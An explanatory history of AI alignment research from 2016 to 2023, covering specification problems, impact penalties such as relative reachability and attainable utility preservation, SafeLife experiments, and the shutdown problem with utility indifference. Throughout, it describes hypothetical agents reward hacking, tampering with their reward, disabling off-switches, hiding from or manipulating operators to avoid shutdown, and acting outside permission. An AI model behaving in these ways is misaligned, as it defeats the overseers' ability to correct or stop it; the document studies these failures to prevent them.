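# How alignment research moved from specific safety problems to learning from human feedback, 2016–2023

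## What were the two kinds of alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. In 2016, much of the technical work addressed one kind of failure at a time, such as a robot breaking things on the way to its goal or an agent stopping its operators from switching it off. By 2023, the best-resourced groups were instead training large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) on people's judgements of their output, and looking for ways to keep those judgements reliable as the models became more capable.

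Researchers on both sides of this change described their problems using terms from reinforcement learning, so this section starts by defining a few of those terms.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each step the agent is in some state (for a cleaning robot, where it stands and what is lying around), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that sets this number for each state or action, and training pushes the agent to increase its reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

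The agent has to care about later rewards as well as the next one. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. Many algorithms work by estimating a Q-value for each action:

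$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

A Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value. This procedure doesn't check whether the reward function is a good one.

### The specification problem

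The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective that captures what people want, including what they forget to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gives the best-known illustration. It describes an office cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way. Knocking the vase over is faster than going round it and carries no penalty, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and things nobody thought of. An objective that covers one part of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and an agent that optimises it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on the task.

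A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) made the idea computable. The researchers, mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built small environments that look like chessboards, each with two scoring rules. The agent receives the reward $R$ but never sees the performance function $R^*$, which scores what the designers really want. If $R$ and $R^*$ are the same, they called the challenge a robustness problem, because the agent has the right objective but may still pursue it badly. If the two differ, it is a specification problem.

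In their side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. $R^*$ subtracts a further 10 if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can never be moved back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this environment, reports that pushing the box straight down earns $R = 45$ but only $R^* = 35$, while a detour that pushes it sideways earns 43 on both. An agent with perfect Q-values for $R$ chooses the damaging route because it scores higher on $R$, and further training on $R$ would only make it choose that route more reliably.

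Leike and colleagues conceded that grading an agent on a rule it cannot observe looks unfair, but argued that real deployments are likely to put agents in this position. The problem is worse outside a toy environment, because the designer doesn't have $R^*$ written down either. It is only implicit in what the designer would want.

### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed five problems and sorted them by where in the design of a system the mistake enters.

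| Where things go wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| The right objective costs too much to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers |
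| The objective is right but learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes badly | Robustness to distributional shift | Use methods from the factory floor in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking are easy to confuse. A side effect is a change to the agent's surroundings that its task did not require and that people did not want. For example, a robot might move a box as instructed but break a vase on the way. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers intended. A cleaning robot, for instance, might score well while the office stays dirty.

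In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a podcast interview for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Amodei explained scalable oversight by describing a robot that asks every person in the building about every object it finds. The robot would always do the right thing, but nobody would buy one that asked so many questions. A useful robot has to ask a few times and then predict the answers, which can depend on small details. For example, a concert ticket is rubbish if the concert was yesterday but valuable if it is tomorrow. The term "scalable oversight" now covers methods for judging any AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided.

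Machine learning already had sizeable literatures on safe exploration and distributional shift, and the paper largely reviewed them. Wrong objectives had received much less study, so the six researchers offered what they called preliminary ideas on that topic. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper for Google, called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

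### The remedies the paper proposed

For side effects, the most direct proposal was to penalise change. A designer could subtract from the reward some multiple of the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because the agent would then resist every change, including those made by other people. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have followed under a passive policy $\pi_{null}$, such as standing still, so that the agent isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. But it isn't always clear what "passive" should mean, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. A designer could instead use a policy already known to be safe as the baseline. Every version also depends on how the designer describes states and measures distance. A spinning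 fan, for example, may count as constant or as always changing. Later researchers developed these sketches into impact measures, formulas that score how much an agent changes the world or its options so that designers can penalise large changes.

A related proposal was to penalise influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. The candidate measure was empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future states, which is roughly the number of bits of control the agent has. The paper itself listed three problems with this measure. A button that cuts power to a million homes adds only one bit to an agent's empowerment. If someone merely writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment rises to the maximum. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash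 a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

The other suggestions for avoiding side effects relied more on learning. Designers could train the impact penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They could make the agent uncertain about its reward function, with a prior belief that random changes are more often bad than good. Or the agent could work with a person and infer that person's goals, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. An agent that did this well would avoid harmful side effects because it understood what people cared about, but the paper described practical systems of this kind as a long way off.

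Reward hacking has several causes, and the remedies differ with the cause. Sometimes the agent sees only part of the world and can raise its score by closing its eyes. Sometimes the designer has picked a proxy that stops matching the goal once the agent optimizes for it. For example, a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain. The hardest case arises because something physical, such as a sensor, a chip or a person, has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it. This is reward tampering, the form of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that produces its reward or feedback. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about setups with a human in the reward loop, where the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that human. Their concern is notable because two of them next worked on learning from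 human feedback, which puts a human in that loop.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made ten suggestions against reward hacking. Some would make the reward harder to fool, by combining several rewards, capping its size, or making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the learner rates highly but a person would not. Others would keep the learner from interfering with its reward, by using a sandbox, training it so that it cannot tell how its reward is produced, or fixing the reward function in advance. "Model lookahead" would score an agent's plans as well as its results, so that a designer could penalise a plan to overwrite the reward function. Penalties would no longer work once the agent had overwritten it. Trip wires are deliberate weaknesses that an agent should leave alone. Operators monitor them and can stop the agent if it exploits one.

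The paper pointed out flaws in most of these proposals. Capping the reward does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, a reward function fixed in advance cannot be adjusted after later mistakes, and a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and cause harm elsewhere. The paper concluded that a full solution seemed very difficult.

### Two agendas, and the people who worked on both

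A problem-specific agenda is research that defines one failure, such as side effects, and builds a remedy for that failure alone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a good example. The suite covers eight problems, including side effects, interruption and the absent supervisor (in which an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching). For each specification problem, the goal is an algorithm that works across many environments. In the notation above, the designer keeps $R$ and adds what is missing, such as an impact penalty. The approach is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests current language models on the same gridworlds and sorts its results under the suite's two headings, specification and robustness.

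A feedback-based agenda is research that trains systems on human evaluations of their behaviour and tries to improve those evaluations. The designer trains a model to estimate $R^*$ from people's reactions instead of writing $R$ by hand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the reward function is given in the standard setting, while in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the system has to learn it. The appeal, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), was "to remove the need for humans to write goal functions".

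*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave the fullest early statement of this agenda. It split the work into learning a reward function from the user and then training a policy to optimise it. It explicitly assumed that models can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The plan needs more when people can no longer judge the outcome unaided, so OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) added two aims to training on human feedback: training AI systems to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research.

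The two agendas overlapped from the start. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included scalable oversight among its five problems in 2016. It suggested, among other approaches, training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions wherever nobody had given a real one, which is close to how RLHF works. The paper also predicted that progress on oversight would help with the other problems. For example, a robot would gain nothing by hiding a mess under the rug if its final reward depended on infrequent but reliable human judgments.

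Some researchers worked on both agendas. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the 2016 paper and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), which trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips and cited the 2016 paper among the concerns behind the work. Schulman, another of the six who wrote the 2016 paper, joined Christiano and Leike on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), which trained OpenAI's language models in a similar way. Leike worked on the human-preferences paper in June 2017, the gridworlds paper that November and the reward-modelling agenda a year after that. Three of his gridworlds co-authors, Martic, Everitt and Legg, also co-wrote the reward-modelling paper.

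Amodei, at least, seems to have regarded the feedback work as a continuation. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he argued that machine learning had become good at prediction and action while the ability to specify complex goals lagged behind, and he offered the human-preferences paper as an example of the research needed to catch up. So the shift was mainly in where researchers put their effort. It still affected the older work, because Leike and colleagues listed side effects and off-switch problems among the failures that a good enough learned reward should eliminate, which would make separate remedies unnecessary.

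Why researchers shifted is a separate question from whether they were right to, because people can follow fashion into the better research programme or leave a good one for reasons that looked sound at the time. Evidence about why they shifted includes what they wrote when they changed course, where the jobs and money were, and which results had disappointed them. Whether they were right depends on how systems trained with human feedback behave when they have the chance to break things, resist shutdown or tamper with their own scores.

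## What did research on side effects and impact measures achieve?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers turned the impact penalty sketched by Amodei and colleagues in 2016 into formulas that a program could compute, and tested them in simulated worlds. The formulas worked well in very small worlds and less reliably in a much larger one. They also measured only how much an agent changed its environment, not whether anybody minded the change, and more computing power would not fix that.

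### A task reward minus a penalty

Most of the proposals have the same form. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The next state is $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, a state to compare it with. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between them into a number, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that number counts against the task reward. (Some papers write $\lambda$ for this weight.)

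Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind preferred penalizing irreversible actions to prohibiting them, because some tasks require such actions. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, for example, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward. With a penalty, the agent can make the omelette if the reward is large enough, and the same penalty can still deter it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

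### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. This works if nothing but the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to resist changes unrelated to its task, as the 2016 paper warned. Krakovna and colleagues called this interference and illustrated it with a small gridworld of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent is penalized when the customer eats it, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

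The inaction baseline, which builds on the 2016 idea of a passive policy, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the result of its task after collecting the reward. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an agent that has rescued the vase keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

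To remove this incentive, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue later.

But comparing one step at a time misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent did anything at that step. The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing from now on, starting from both the state its action produces and the baseline state, and it is penalized for the difference between the two predicted futures.

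Doing nothing can also cause harm, as the 2016 paper had noted. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent driving this car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that researchers would need a way to design safe baselines before they could use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

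### Relative reachability

The designer also needs a deviation measure. One candidate is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_{\pi}(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is close to 1 for a state a few steps away and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and the world has no randomness, it is simply 1 for every state the agent can get to and 0 for the rest.

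A penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. The penalty also fails in the box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Pushing the box sideways leaves the agent on the far side of it, so the agent can move the box back but cannot restore the exact starting state. The careful route therefore gets the same penalty as jamming the box into a corner.

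Relative reachability avoids this problem by considering every state, not only the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{z} \max\bigl(0,\ R(b; z) - R(x; z)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's present state, $b$ is the baseline state, and $z$ runs through all $m$ possible states. For each $z$, the formula takes how reachable $z$ is from $b$ and subtracts how reachable it is from $x$. Taking the maximum with 0 discards any gains, so the result is the average loss of reachability. The penalty is larger for pushing a box into a corner than for pushing it sideways, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

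Consider a room with four possible states: the agent is on the left or the right, and a vase is intact or broken. Let $\gamma_r = 1$. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking it, the agent can reach only the two in which the vase is broken, so

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.5$$

Suppose the short path across the room breaks the vase and gives a reward of 1, while a detour leaves the vase intact and gives a reward of 0.9. The penalty lowers the short path's value to $1 - 0.5\beta$ and leaves the detour's at 0.9. The agent takes the detour only if $0.9 > 1 - 0.5\beta$, which means $\beta > 0.2$.

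If the vase were a cobweb that the owner of the room would be glad to lose, walking through it would still make two of the four states unreachable. The penalty would still be 0.5, and an agent with $\beta$ above 0.2 would still go around it. Lindner and colleagues objected more generally that effects can be bad, neutral or good, but the existing measures depended only on their size. Impact measures rely on the assumption that people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it, so large changes are usually bad. That seems reasonable for a furnished living room but much less so for a building site.

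As a partial answer, Krakovna and colleagues had suggested giving each state a weight $w_s$ and learning the weights from human feedback. This could fix the cobweb problem, but it would again rely on the human judgements that a general penalty was supposed to make less necessary.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The simplest proposal from 2016 had measured how far the world had moved from its starting state, and relative reachability measured which states the agent could no longer reach.

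The designer supplies $k$ auxiliary reward functions, each representing a goal that the agent is not currently pursuing. For each goal $i$, the agent learns Q-values $Q_i(s,a)$, which assume that it will pursue that goal as well as possible after taking action $a$. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the changes across all $k$ goals:

$$\text{PENALTY} = |\Delta_1| + \cdots + |\Delta_k|, \qquad \Delta_i = Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

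The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}, \qquad \text{SCALE} = Q_1(s,\varnothing) + \cdots + Q_k(s,\varnothing)$$

$R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight. Dividing by SCALE expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the result.

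The argument for this penalty is that designers will probably get $R$ wrong and correct it later, and a correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it would need for the corrected task. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many goals will therefore often preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if the right one isn't one of them. The auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues used reward functions that assigned a random number to each state.

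AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

If attainable utility preservation (AUP) is given one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, it becomes roughly the same as relative reachability, except in how it treats gains. In practice, AUP can take less computation, because it needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal the designer chooses, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

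### Tests in small gridworlds

In 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, but no impact measure. Leike and colleagues trained both algorithms for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to collect the visible reward, whether or not they could move the box back afterwards. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

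Four of the eight people behind that suite then worked on relative reachability with Kumar. They trained a simple Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each world and scored it from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible behaviour), averaging over 20 runs. These are the results for relative reachability with discounting:

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
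|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box in the way | 0 | High | High | High |

The agent with no penalty did well in two of the three worlds, sushi and vase, which tested whether a penalty would create a new problem. Only the box world tested whether a penalty would solve the original one. For each penalty and each world, the researchers also chose the value of $\beta$ that scored best on the hidden performance function. The designer of a real system would not have access to that function.

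Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect and a hidden penalty of 2 for causing it. The full version of AUP, which used 30 random auxiliary goals and a perfect model of the world, achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline did so in three. In the other two, it put a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt and disabled an off-switch. An ordinary Q-learner achieved the best outcome in two.

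This is weaker evidence for auxiliary goals than it looks, because Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it made the same two design choices. A version of AUP that worked without a model of the world failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead.

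The experiments suggested a way to set the weight $\lambda$ without a hidden score. In these worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled SCALE, and the net reward was $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished. A designer could start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent began to do useful work, which is safer than starting low and raising it after an accident.

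### The future-tasks method

The formulas so far had worked in tests without much theory behind them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a measure from a reason why side effects matter, namely that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their method pays the agent a bonus for remaining able to do future tasks:

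$$B(s) = \beta\, D \sum_i p_i\, v_i(s), \qquad v_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$B(s)$ is the bonus in the current state $s$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$. In the experiments, each task was to reach a particular state, and every state was equally likely to be the goal. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete task $i$ from $s$, so $v_i$ is higher for tasks the agent can complete quickly. $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1 - \gamma$ otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

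This version still causes interference, because some future tasks involve the sushi and the agent can keep them possible by taking it. To prevent this, the researchers added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only once both agents have completed it, which changes the value to

$$v_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{M_i}\right]$$

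where $s'$ is the reference agent's state and $M_i$ is the number of steps the slower of the two agents needs, which is the larger of $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$. The customer has eaten the reference agent's sushi, so the real agent gets nothing for saving its own. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without randomness, no policy can earn more of this bonus than the policy of doing nothing.

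They also showed that in such a world the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If the agent needs $n$ steps to reach some state and the reference agent needs $n'$, relative reachability penalizes the agent by $\max(0, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$, which equals $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$. The agent cannot affect $\gamma^{n'}$, so its incentives depend only on the second term, which is exactly the future-task value. The paper's main contribution was therefore a justification for an existing measure.

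The tests counted side effects per episode, except in the sushi world, where they counted acts of interference. In the two puzzles, the agent collected coins with boxes in its way.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
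| Future tasks with a reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle, but it still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no bonus.

The paper also reopened the question of baselines, because its reference agent does nothing from the start, not just for one step. Krakovna and colleagues defended this choice with the example of an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under a stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the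 door. A baseline that runs from the start does reward closing the door, but it also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2021 and judged the problem of offsetting unsolved, because each available baseline either removed useful offsetting or permitted the harmful kind.

Krakovna and colleagues discussed human feedback as an alternative in their 2018 and 2020 papers. They were unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects in general, and expected a built-in reward or penalty to be more reliable. They also suggested combining the two, for example by learning from people which future tasks are likely.

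### SafeLife

Gridworlds with one vase and one goal could expose obvious flaws in an impact measure, but they couldn't show whether it would work in a complicated world. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in that game's grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way.

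A SafeLife agent moves around a grid and earns points for creating patterns in blue squares or removing red patterns. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward. To score side effects, SafeLife lets the board run for another 1,000 steps after the episode, records where green cells tend to be, and does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. The score is roughly how far the cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't memorise a single layout. The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type.

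Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static levels, the penalty made agents safer but worse at the task. When the task was to remove patterns, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, but it also reduced the share of the task completed from 0.76 to 0.70.

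The penalty backfired on levels with spawners, which are cells that keep producing new yellow patterns at random. A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced damage to green patterns only from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agents destroyed new growth to keep the board close to its starting state, the same interference as in the sushi restaurant. When the only task was to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

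A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, so random rewards for individual states would have been too hard to learn from. The researchers let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each observation into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this meaningless reward, then trained on the real task with the penalty.

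The table compares AUP with PPO without a penalty, and then describes a simple penalty on changes from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Simple state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher than PPO | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Same as PPO | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
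| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create patterns with spawners present | 39% | 111% of PPO | Usually no reward at all |

AUP's results are the best evidence that an impact measure could work outside a toy world. In the spawner levels, AUP avoided more than half the damage and still earned more reward, without being told which cells mattered. But the benefit varied a lot between tasks, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. AUP also caused fewer side effects than PPO in separate runs on easy levels, including some with a new level in every episode. Turner and colleagues said they were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, the opposite of what had happened in the small gridworlds.

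### How far the work had got by 2023, and what followed

SafeLife remained the demanding test for this research. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent, which could then guide agents on other tasks. This helps only where something already measures side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) combined the two AUP papers and again used SafeLife as the complex environment. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applied a related idea to robot planning. Its simulated robot chose where to put blocks by estimating how much each placement would hinder later tasks. The robot avoided putting a block where it would soon have to move it again, but the researchers drew those later tasks from a known set. The impact measures themselves had still been tested only in simulated games and grids, and their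 designers had not shown how to apply them to a language model, whose "state" might include a company's email and files.

Language-model agents later made the problem practical. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 15.2% of runs on email, calendar and ticket tasks. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' harmful or irreversible actions through evaluations, whereas the older work built the penalty into training. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) revived another idea from 2016 by estimating how much influence an agent has over its surroundings, but did not penalise that influence.

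The AUP formula has also reappeared in work on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) kept the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replaced the Q-values with scores from weaker language models acting as overseers. The method raises the penalty weight after a violation and lowers it after safe actions. In a text adventure game, it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same reward. The overseers scored actions for things like harm and honesty, so this penalty, unlike AUP's, can depend on whether an effect is bad as well as on how large it is. The method also needs to recognise violations after they happen, a requirement that AUP's random goals were meant to avoid.

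## What did research on interruptible agents and reward tampering achieve?

Impact penalties limit the damage an agent does while pursuing a badly chosen objective. Other researchers asked how people could stop such an agent or correct its objective. Either would usually lower the reward the agent expects, which gives it a reason to resist. Between 2015 and 2020, they proved that certain designs remove this reason, and they tested one design in a 3D simulation. Most of the designs leave shutdown or correction out of the agent's calculations, so the agent has no reason to resist the off-switch or to keep it working.

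### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), gave the problem its standard form. Three of the four researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and the fourth, Armstrong, worked at Oxford. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The researchers studied shutdown because it is the crudest kind of correction and therefore the easiest to analyse.

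In their model, the agent takes a first action $a_1$, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a second action $a_2$. It chooses both actions to maximise expected utility, a number that plays the same role here as the return. The programmers have written a normal utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which favours shutting down safely. They need to combine these into a single function $U$ that meets five conditions:

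1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third condition on the list, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

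An obvious approach is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and to pay the agent a fixed amount for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 1 unit of normal utility, the agent can distract the programmers and lower the chance to 10%, or provoke them and raise it to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

| Payment for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Distract them | Provoke them |
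|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does not try to influence whether the programmers press the shutdown button only when its reward for being shut down is close to what normal operation is worth. Soares and colleagues proved this in general. If the reward is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to make them press it, and might deliberately do harm to bring this about.

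Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button, but rejected the idea. An agent with such penalties still gains from changing what its programmers believe, so it has a reason to search for methods the penalties don't cover. The researchers thought it unwise to run such a search even if it would probably fail, and wanted an agent with no incentive to search.

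### Utility indifference

A payment of exactly 10 works in the table, but the value of normal operation changes as the agent acts and learns. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, shutdown suddenly costs it more. Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong had proposed, therefore adjusts the payment for each first action:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

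$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term of $f$ compensates the agent for what it would have gained without a press, and the second cancels what it expects to gain from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press. After a press, $f$ is fixed and the agent chooses its second action according to $U_S$ alone, so it shuts down. Before that, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and believes that nobody will press the button.

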